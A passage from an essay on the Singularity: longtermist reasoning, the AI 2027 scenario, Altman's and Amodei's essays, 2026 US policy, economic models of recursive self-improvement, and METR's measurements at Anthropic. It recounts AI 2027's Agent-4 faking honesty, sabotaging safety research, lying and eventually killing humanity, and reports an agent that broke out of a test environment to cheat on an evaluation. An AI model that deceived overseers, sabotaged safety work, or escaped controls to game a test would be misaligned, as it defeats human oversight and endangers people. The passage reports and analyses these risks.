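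This is why critics accuse longtermists of fanaticism, meaning a willingness to let tiny chances of enormous outcomes decide everything. In 2007 Yudkowsky called the problem "Pascal's mugging". In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill an unimaginable number of people by magic if he doesn't get it. However little you believe him, he can name a number large enough that paying is the better choice in a simple expected-value calculation. Karnofsky rejected the argument that "even an infinitesimal chance" of the institute being right was enough to justify a donation. But he later noted that the institute itself had consistently opposed such reasoning, though many of its supporters used it.

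Longtermists often reply that the risk from AI is not tiny. One donor may have a very small chance of preventing disaster, but so does one voter of deciding an election, and few people consider voting fanatical. Many small contributions can add up to a large change in the risk. This answers the objection about the probability of catastrophe but not the one about the size of the future, which still depends on a long period of safety that may be very unlikely.

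The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas offer a different defence, that every alternative has bad consequences too. Suppose a person holds a ticket that will almost certainly save one life, and is offered in exchange a ticket that would save vastly more lives but is 0.1 per cent less likely to work. Refusing seems absurdly timid. If the same offer keeps coming, each exchange looks as good as the last, but after 20,000 exchanges the chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 500 million. To avoid that result, the person must refuse some exchange that looks clearly worthwhile, or give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The puzzle shows that nobody has a comfortable rule for tiny probabilities, but it gives no reason to trust the particular probabilities in longtermists' calculations.

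The best reply may be to leave the far future out of the argument. If AI had a 1 in 10 chance of killing everyone this century, the expected toll would be about 830 million of the people alive in 2026. Cutting that chance by one percentage point would save 83 million lives in expectation. Ord's 1 in 10 estimate also covers disasters that leave survivors, so using it here overstates the toll, but even a tenth of these figures would justify a great deal of spending. If AI is as dangerous as Ord thinks, the case for making it a top priority doesn't need the astronomical numbers of future lives. It depends on those numbers, and has all their problems, if the danger is extremely small.

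### Effective altruism without longtermism, and longtermism without a Singularity

Effective altruists do not have to be longtermists. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025), its grants for global health have saved more than 100,000 lives. The foundation has set aside $175 million in 2026 for programmes that GiveWell recommends. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists AI safety as one of about a dozen causes the foundation supports. Roughly a third of its giving in 2025 went to AI. In recent surveys of the movement by the research group Rethink Priorities, AI risk and global poverty have both ranked near the top, and the most involved members have leaned more towards AI and other long-term risks.

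Longtermists do not have to expect a Singularity either. Someone who thinks machines will never match people can still worry about an engineered plague, a nuclear war or a dictatorship that lasts for centuries, and believe that future victims matter as much as present ones. Bostrom's calculation for a billion years on Earth includes no AI. But they need a reason other than the Singularity to expect a long future before they can claim that reducing this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred million lives.

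Believing in the Singularity does not make someone a longtermist. Kurzweil takes dozens of supplements a day in the hope of living to see it, and the ten-million-year delay that Bostrom was willing to accept would defeat that aim.

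## The Singularity told by AI companies and forecasters, 2025 and 2026

Good, Vinge and Bostrom wrote about machines that nobody yet knew how to build. By 2025, some of the people writing about the Singularity ran companies trying to build them, and others had recently resigned from such companies. Two accounts published ten weeks apart that year both rely on AI speeding up AI research, but one ends with humanity either dead or subject to a small committee, and the other with abundance for everyone.

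### *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) told the story month by month, as fiction backed by forecasting models. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked on governance at OpenAI and left in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Eli Lifland is a forecaster with a strong record. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises to see how events might unfold.

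"AI 2027" follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that trains its models above all to help with AI research. The story describes the company's pace with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 3 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in three weeks without AI help, including the time its experiments take.

| Date in the story | Best system | Multiplier | Ability |
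|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Codes well under close management |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Nearly matches the best research engineers |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Outdoes the best programmers |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | Does most of the research |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | Matches the best human AI researchers |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Outdoes every human AI researcher |

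In the scenario AI 2027, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. In March of that year, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 top programmers working at 30 times human speed, or 1.5 million working at normal speed. Its research goes only four times as fast, because programming is just one part of research and experiments need scarce computing power. Algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate, so making algorithmic research 10 times as fast speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

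The plot depends on the multiplier rising from 4 to 50 in six months. In March the machines still lack "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running, so OpenBrain trains them in it by setting thousands of copies to work on research problems together. AI 2027 dates each later milestone by estimating how long people alone would take to reach it, then shortening that time to allow for help from AI. If people would need ten years, an average multiplier of 20 cuts this to six months. Both the time people would need and the multiplier are guesses about research that nobody has done. AI 2027 says the changes it sets in 2027 could plausibly happen five times faster or slower.

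The danger comes from how OpenBrain trains Agent-4. It rewards Agent-4 for completing hard tasks and for appearing honest, because it can check for real honesty in only a few subjects. Agent-4 ends up caring about research success and treating its rules as a nuisance. Researchers become suspicious when adding random noise to Agent-4 *improves* its work on safety, which suggests it had been using some of its ability to sabotage that work. By then China, which has stolen Agent-2, is two months behind. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4.

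In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4, and Agent-5 wins officials' trust by giving them excellent advice. The American and Chinese systems persuade their governments to enter an arms race, then to sign a peace treaty that replaces both systems with a joint successor. That successor serves neither population, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

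In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate. When questioned separately, the copies tell contradictory lies, and the company shuts them down. Their replacement has to reason in plain English, so people can see when it is plotting, but the multiplier drops from 70 to 20. The US government protects the country's lead by giving OpenBrain most of its American rivals' computing power. By April 2028 OpenBrain has a superintelligence that does what it is told, although the company's safety team can't be certain of that. The superintelligence answers to a committee of between ten and twenty executives and officials. The story ends with a world government under American control, where people are rich but have very little say. AI 2027 recommends neither ending, though it considers slowing down the better choice.

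### Errors and revised dates

Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that vaguer claims are more likely to be true. A plot with ten independent steps, each 80 per cent likely, has an 11 per cent chance of happening as written. Readers tend to find a vivid story more believable than a vague one, even though added detail makes it less likely. But a detailed forecast is much easier to check.

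The model behind the date has drawn more serious criticism. It relied on measurements by the research group METR of the length of programming tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. That length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. The forecasters thought the doubling time might well keep shrinking. In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal objected that a curve of this kind reaches infinity at a finite date, as von Foerster's does. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. This holds whether AI can now manage one-hour tasks or one-second tasks, so present ability has little effect on the date.

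A month later the forecasters revised their model, which delayed its median date by a year and a half. They also found that a curve in one of their published graphs had not come from the model, and corrected it that December. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the original timeline, had estimated that superhuman programmers would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

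In April 2025, the authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were already later. Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer was 2030. Their forecasts moved later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a slightly easier milestone, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

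In the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project wrote that the method based on task length had "huge weaknesses" and added two other methods, one based on company revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the programming method, Kokotajlo estimated that AI already doubled programmers' speed, that the speed added by AI doubled every five months, and that the milestone corresponded to 20 times normal speed. The added speed must then grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of spring 2028. If AI made programmers only 20 per cent faster then, the same calculation gives spring 2029.

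All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weak evidence, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and admitted they might have unconsciously leaned towards the answers they already believed.

The project has also graded the scenario against events, first in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and again that summer.

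| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| $18 billion in annual revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation in June 2025 | Reached by October 2025 |
| Leader 3–9 months ahead of its American rivals | 0–2 months |
| China about six months behind | About seven months |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | Did not happen |

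The authors judged that AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace in February 2026 and at 70 to 90 per cent by the summer. That is a good result for a forecast many readers took for science fiction, though the authors assessed it themselves. The prediction that matters most to the plot, the research speed-up, did badly. One of the forecasters explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. The successes come from the part of the scenario that extended existing trends. They don't show that research can run 50 times faster, and both endings depend on something like that.

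In July 2026 the group published the advice that *AI 2027* had left out. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the new plan calls for the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies would publish nearly everything except the models themselves. Rodriguez and Cox describe a decade spent on alignment and on spreading power widely, while the economy would still roughly double every year. Vice President JD Vance has read *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo told Axios that the new plan was worth recommending even if nobody listened.

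### *The Gentle Singularity*

In June 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He argued that the change was much less strange than people had expected, because wonders soon become routine. For example, people marvel that AI can write a good paragraph, and before long they ask when it will write a good novel.

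The event horizon is an odd image for Altman to choose. In Vinge's tradition it marks the limit of what anyone can foresee, yet Altman forecasts systems with original insights in 2026 and useful robots in 2027. He also says that progress follows "one smooth curve", which looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An exponential curve looks like that from every point on it, so no point is a break. Altman is therefore using the word "singularity" without most of its earlier meaning.

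Altman's mechanism is more traditional. Scientists already use AI to do AI research faster, which he calls "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Profits pay for more data centres, and robots will eventually build other robots. If a million robots doubled in number every year, there would be about a billion after ten years. Altman expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s and the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of electricity. He promises "intelligence too cheap to meter", echoing a 1954 prediction about electricity by the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission that never came true.

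Altman expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expects people to find new things to do, as they did after the Industrial Revolution. He suggests first solving alignment, so that AI reliably pursues what people collectively want in the long run. He gives social media feeds as an example of misaligned AI, because they serve people's short-term wishes at the expense of their long-term ones. Once alignment is solved, he wants superintelligence to become cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country".

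This order is sensible, but by Altman's own account the takeoff began before anyone had completed the first step. He doesn't say what OpenAI should do if superintelligence arrives before alignment is solved. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Altman was offering reassurance when things would turn out badly by default.

| Question | *AI 2027* | *The Gentle Singularity* |
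|---|---|---|
| What drives the change? | AI that automates AI research | The same, plus investment and robots |
| When does it come? | Superintelligence in December 2027 | It has begun; life changes most in the 2030s |
| What is the danger? | AI with its own aims, or a few people who control it | Misaligned AI, lost jobs, concentrated power |
| How does it end? | Extinction, or an American-led world government | Growing abundance, with no final state |
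| What should people do? | Slow down by treaty (the 2026 plan) | Solve alignment, then share access widely |

The two accounts disagree more about whether anyone will solve alignment in time than about the technology. Everyday experience may not show which is right, because 2028 and 2029 in the race ending would feel as gentle as the years Altman describes. People enjoy new medicines, generous incomes and a new peace, and they grow more trusting with every week that nothing goes wrong.

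In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, linked this remark to the attack on Hugging Face days earlier, in which an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, replied that the agent was pursuing a task people had set and that OpenAI could still shut it down. Both points are correct, but an agent that commits a serious crime to pass a test is close to what *AI 2027* warns about.

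### Amodei and Andreessen

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described how AI could turn out well in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024; unrelated to the critical account of Kurzweil with the same title). He expected powerful AI, which he called "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years, defeating most diseases and helping to end poverty. He rejected the idea of an instant transformation, which he called "the Singularity", because experiments, factories and institutions take time, however intelligent the AI is.

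Amodei's next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), warned of AI systems with aims of their own, terrorists with biological weapons and permanent dictatorship. It recommended controls on chip exports and legal limits on AI surveillance. Amodei thought AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help (quoted in Lockwood). He called the coming period a "rite of passage", both turbulent and inevitable. Quartz summarised the essay as saying that the prize is so great that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow down. If so, the remedy has to come from outside the companies, and calling the race inevitable makes outside intervention harder to achieve.

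Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, opposed any slowdown. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) cites Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and describes markets and technology as a machine that should spiral upwards forever, so his story, too, has no final state. He lists "existential risk" among the ideas of a campaign against progress, and says that slowing AI leads to preventable deaths, which he calls "a form of murder". Counting lives can also support a delay. About 60 million people die each year, and 1 per cent of the world's population is about 83 million. Even if AI would abolish death the day it arrived, a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore save more lives, in expectation, than would be lost by waiting.

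### Washington in the autumn of 2026

On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" here means any AI. An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use the term but did not change the legal definition of AI, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. The accord's commitments are voluntary and more modest than its title suggests. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

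Also in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which uses "superintelligence" in a sense closer to Bostrom's. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected that the list of traits would make today's AI illegal. Congress has not passed the bill, and in November Casar said his priority was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, the process that Good, Altman and Kokotajlo all describe. Lawmakers would have to decide how much help from AI counts as recursive self-improvement, now that AI writes much of the code at the companies concerned.

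The leaders of those companies quarrelled in November over whether people should ever hand decisions to a superintelligence. Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decisions over, and in many cases should. Sam Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, then argued for keeping humans in charge. Amodei told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek, but Axios stood by its report. Amodei also said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car.

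Amodei's distinction is clear in extreme cases, but taking advice from an AI falls between them. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, officials keep accepting recommendations from a system that is usually right until they can no longer manage without it, though they never vote to give up power.

Anthropic faced a broader attack on 18 November, the day before its shares began trading. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety said Anthropic was "not a safe AI company" because it warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to go faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

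Anthropic has long defended its work as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who take safety seriously among the leaders. It also says it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. The bet fails if a careful competitor mainly makes the others hurry, and nobody has a good way to measure whether this is happening. A promise to pause was one of the clearer differences between the company and its rivals, so dropping it weakened Anthropic's case, even if a pause by one company alone would have achieved little.

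### Who benefits from the story

Many people suspect that the Singularity is a sales pitch. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says that many of Altman's statements seem more like "hustles" or "pitches" than serious thought about the future. Some people called the Hugging Face attack a marketing stunt. Quartz wrote that Amodei delivered his warning "from a podium built out of venture capital". Warnings can help a large AI company in two ways. They imply that its product is powerful enough that it might end the world, and they may lead to safety rules that large companies can afford but that would ruin small ones.

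The suspicion is reasonable. Altman calls OpenAI "a superintelligence research company", and investors will pay more for a share in a company building superintelligence than in one making good office software. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, published in Faster, Please!, calls him "hardly a disinterested observer", though its writer shares much of his optimism.

But commercial interest can't explain where the story came from. Good published his argument in 1965 and Vinge his in 1993, when neither had an AI to sell. It also doesn't explain why people accept losses to repeat the warning. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take them. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio,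 who recommended *AI 2027*, is a university professor. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people went against the AI companies' commercial interest by signing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it.

Most of these people have some financial interest in what they say, since authors sell books and institutes need donors. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* mentions that one member of Kokotajlo's team, Jonas Vollmer, works for a firm that invested early in Anthropic. The slowdown the team now recommends would probably reduce the value of that stake, which is a reason to trust the recommendation more.

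Altman, Amodei and Kokotajlo all say that AI is beginning to speed up its own development, but Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, conclude that their companies should keep building. Money seems to affect forecasters' conclusions more than their accounts of how AI will advance. The two executives' claims that stopping is impossible, or that the result will be gentle, therefore need better evidence than their word.

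## Whether AI speeds up its own improvement: models and measurements

Good and Yudkowsky based their arguments on the same feedback that Altman, Amodei and Kokotajlo describe, in which AI speeds up its own improvement. The strength of this feedback therefore matters more to the Singularity thesis than any particular date. Economists have now modeled it, and in 2026 AI companies and outside evaluators published figures that can be used to test the models.

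### A model with two exponents

Let S be the level of AI software, meaning how much research a fixed stock of computer chips can do by running AI. If S doubles, the same chips do the work of twice as many artificial researchers. A minimal model of its growth is

dS/dt = c·S^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how strongly research effort adds to progress. It is usually below 1, because people or machines working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as software improves. Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate of c·S^(λ−β), which rises as software improves if λ is greater than β and falls if it is smaller. This is Sandberg's equation for knowledge, with φ = 1 + λ − β.

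Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. Each later doubling then takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the one before.

| Doubling | λ − β = 0.5 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 8.5 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| 3rd | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 4th | 4.2 months | 12 months | 34 months |
| 5th | 3 months | 12 months | 48 months |
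| First ten together | 40 months | 10 years | 75 years |
| Infinite after | 41 months | never | never |

In the right-hand column, AI does all the research on AI, and every system builds a better one, as Good imagined. Progress still slows down, and a thousandfold improvement takes 75 years. A runaway can also take decades. If λ − β is only 0.05, software becomes infinite in the model after about 29 years, and factors the equation omits could become important in that time.

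### When the computers run short

The equation omits experiments. Researchers test most ideas about AI by training models, and that takes chips. Improving the software increases the number of artificial researchers, but they may have to wait for the same chips.

How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, for example by choosing them better or running smaller ones. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, neither input can replace the other, while above 1, more of one can make up for a shortage of the other without limit. The table shows how much total research effort rises when labour increases and computing power stays fixed, if the two start out equally important.

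| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the effort | 330 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

With an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour can at most double the effort, so runaway improvement stalls early if computing power is fixed.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which gave the estimate of 2.58 in the table. But experiments on models close to the largest size get more expensive as the largest models grow. When they counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, they got −0.10, which is impossible in theory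 but not statistically different from zero.

A runaway is possible under the first estimate. It would be possible under the second only if ideas got *easier* to find as software improved, in which case human researchers could have started one without AI.

Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. The exact fraction would not matter if it stayed constant. However, the assumption also holds constant the number of full-size experiments a company can run, and the second estimate depends on that number.

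Training adds another delay. A new model can take months to train, and if each doubling of S needs a newly trained model, the doubling time can't become arbitrarily short. Researchers might avoid or shorten this delay by updating an existing model or training faster. In 2025, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that searches for better algorithms, cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent.

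### Estimates of the return

The ratio λ/β is roughly the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. A runaway requires a ratio above 1. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, of the research group Forethought, used a central value of 1.2 for this ratio and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They gave a probability of about 60 per cent that fully automated AI research would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and about 20 per cent that it would produce more than ten.

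In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated the threshold for a runaway using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. Each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet the threshold, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to raise Anthropic's research effort by at least 15 per cent.

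The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 that AI made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent. Cunningham and his colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, which would put the gain further below the threshold. But they expect the gain per point to rise as models improve.

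Their threshold depends heavily on how quickly AI algorithms become more efficient, which is uncertain. They assumed that efficiency triples each year while research effort also triples, but they cite another estimate in which efficiency rises tenfold a year. With that figure and nothing else changed, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and the same 9 per cent would indicate a runaway.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to models that treat many weak researchers as equal to one good one. In such a model, enough first-year students could replace the best AI researcher in the world. He separates efficiency, which lets the same chips run more artificial researchers, from capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Runaway improvement requires both, because efficiency gains alone would leave huge numbers of artificial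 researchers waiting for people to finish the remaining tasks, and capability gains alone would spread a fixed number of them over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimated a return of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, though the efficiency figure could plausibly be anything from 0.45 to 2.52. He ran his model many times with values drawn from the uncertain ranges, and a runaway occurred in 49 per cent of runs. That share ranged from zero in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency gains to 85 per cent in the fifth with the fastest. His model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it may overstate the chance of a runaway.

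These central estimates are all fairly close to the threshold, where a small error can reverse the answer. They also share some of their data, so their agreement adds little confidence.

AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total cost falls from 2 units to 1.1, and even making that process free would only cut it to 1. Cunningham and his colleagues expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the unimproved process makes up most of the cost.

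### Yudkowsky and Thorstad

Yudkowsky had asked for models like these long before anyone had the data. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he described the central question as how much a mind's thinking improves when the mind uses it to think better. He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It grew this slowly because it depended on the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that fission products released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

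The speed of a runaway depends on delays as well as returns. An AI that needs new chip factories must wait years to benefit from them, but one that improves its own software could benefit within days. Yudkowsky thought software and any hardware the AI could quickly buy or steal might be enough for an intelligence explosion. Thorstad argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the returns would probably be too low for one.

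Thorstad's evidence includes the falling research productivity that Bloom and his colleagues measured. Yudkowsky had already answered this kind of evidence with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a past pattern may break when its causes change. As in his debate with Hanson, he considered the record of human chip designers weak evidence about designers that can improve themselves. That is a good reason not to extend the trend mechanically, but better designers still have to improve faster than ideas get harder to find, which is again the comparison between λ and β.

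The two also disagree about how much extra computing power helps. Thorstad points to tasks such as chess, where programs have needed exponentially more computing power for steady gains in rating. Yudkowsky called the same possibility an "intelligence fizzle". If returns grow only with the logarithm of the effort, reinvesting them soon adds almost nothing. His counterexample was human evolution, which apparently did not need exponentially more effort for each step, since going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

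Neither the comparison with chess nor the one with human evolution is decisive. A lead of 400 points in a chess rating means odds of about ten to one, and 800 points about a hundred to one, so a steady gain in rating can greatly increase the odds of winning. Evolution does not direct resources toward a goal as an engineering project does. People lived for most of their history without farming or writing, so much of what separates them from other apes today comes from accumulated knowledge, which an AI would start with in written form.

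Yudkowsky was closer to the sceptics on how much adding more minds helps. He discussed the 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of about 50,000 people who voted on their moves over the internet. If combining machines has similar limits, running a million copies of one model will not be enough for an intelligence explosion, and the copies themselves will have to get better.

Thorstad argues that a single slow step can hold back the whole process, however fast the other steps become. Yudkowsky replies that an intelligent agent looks for a way around an obstacle, whereas the uranium bricks in a nuclear pile don't push out a control rod that slows the reaction. Running smaller experiments is one way around a slow step, but even a clever researcher can't always do that. If a method works only in very large models, someone has to train one to find that out.

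Thorstad is right that chips can't shrink forever and energy use can't grow forever, but Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require them to. An intelligence explosion that ended after a thousandfold improvement would still transform the world. Physical limits therefore matter less to the dispute than how far today's software is from its limit, and nobody has a good estimate of that distance.

Thorstad also holds that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. This objection is fair against anyone who says, as Good did, that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It is weaker against the claim that there is a serious risk of one, because people who expect growth to stay steady after machines replace researchers are also making a prediction about something that has never happened.

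### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

The best measurement so far comes from METR, the research group whose task measurements *AI 2027* relied on. Over 11 weeks in the summer and autumn of 2026, its staff examined Anthropic's internal data on models, computing and staffing and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

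That conclusion is partly based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or its models may be less tuned to such tests than its rivals' are.

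The result surprised some forecasters. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. It adds that the acceleration is clearer when unreleased models are included, because the results for released models alone could also fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

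METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. It was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying its release could help other developers. Outsiders can therefore check the estimate of speed much better than the estimate of its cause.

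Doubling the overall rate of AI progress requires a much larger increase in research labour, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If algorithms contribute half of normal progress, as *AI 2027* assumes, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. Algorithmic progress depends on both labour and experiments. If these are equally important and the number of experiments does not change, labour must rise by the square of 3, or ninefold. After allowing for uncertainty in these steps and for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra settled on roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

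Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption about experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computers. In the formula he uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. To triple progress with labour alone, labour must rise more than sevenfold. If research computing also triples, labour only has to triple. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once this extra computing is counted, and that rules limiting research computing would therefore do more to slow it. The extra computing may still be an indirect effect of AI, but a feedback loop that requires more chips is slower and easier to regulate than one that requires only software.

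### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. It is met when the company observes *or expects* progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and the increase plausibly comes from AI. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the private version of the document, the company called it "plausible" that it had exceeded a factor of 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

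METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models", so the statement is a forecast and does not confirm METR's measurement. A company about to sell shares has a legal duty to disclose such a risk, but investors also learn from the disclosure that the company's product is improving very fast.

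### What AI does in the laboratory

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that in October the company's AI agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

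Doubling the success rate in seven months is fast, but a rate of 46 per cent is still too low for long unsupervised projects. If a project needs five of these tasks in a row and nobody corrects the failures, an agent with that success rate will finish about one project in fifty. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Part of the agents' weakness is in judgement. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its Claude models could match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but were still much weaker at choosing goals. This gap may be closing. Cunningham and his colleagues describe a test of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview chose better than the human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025.

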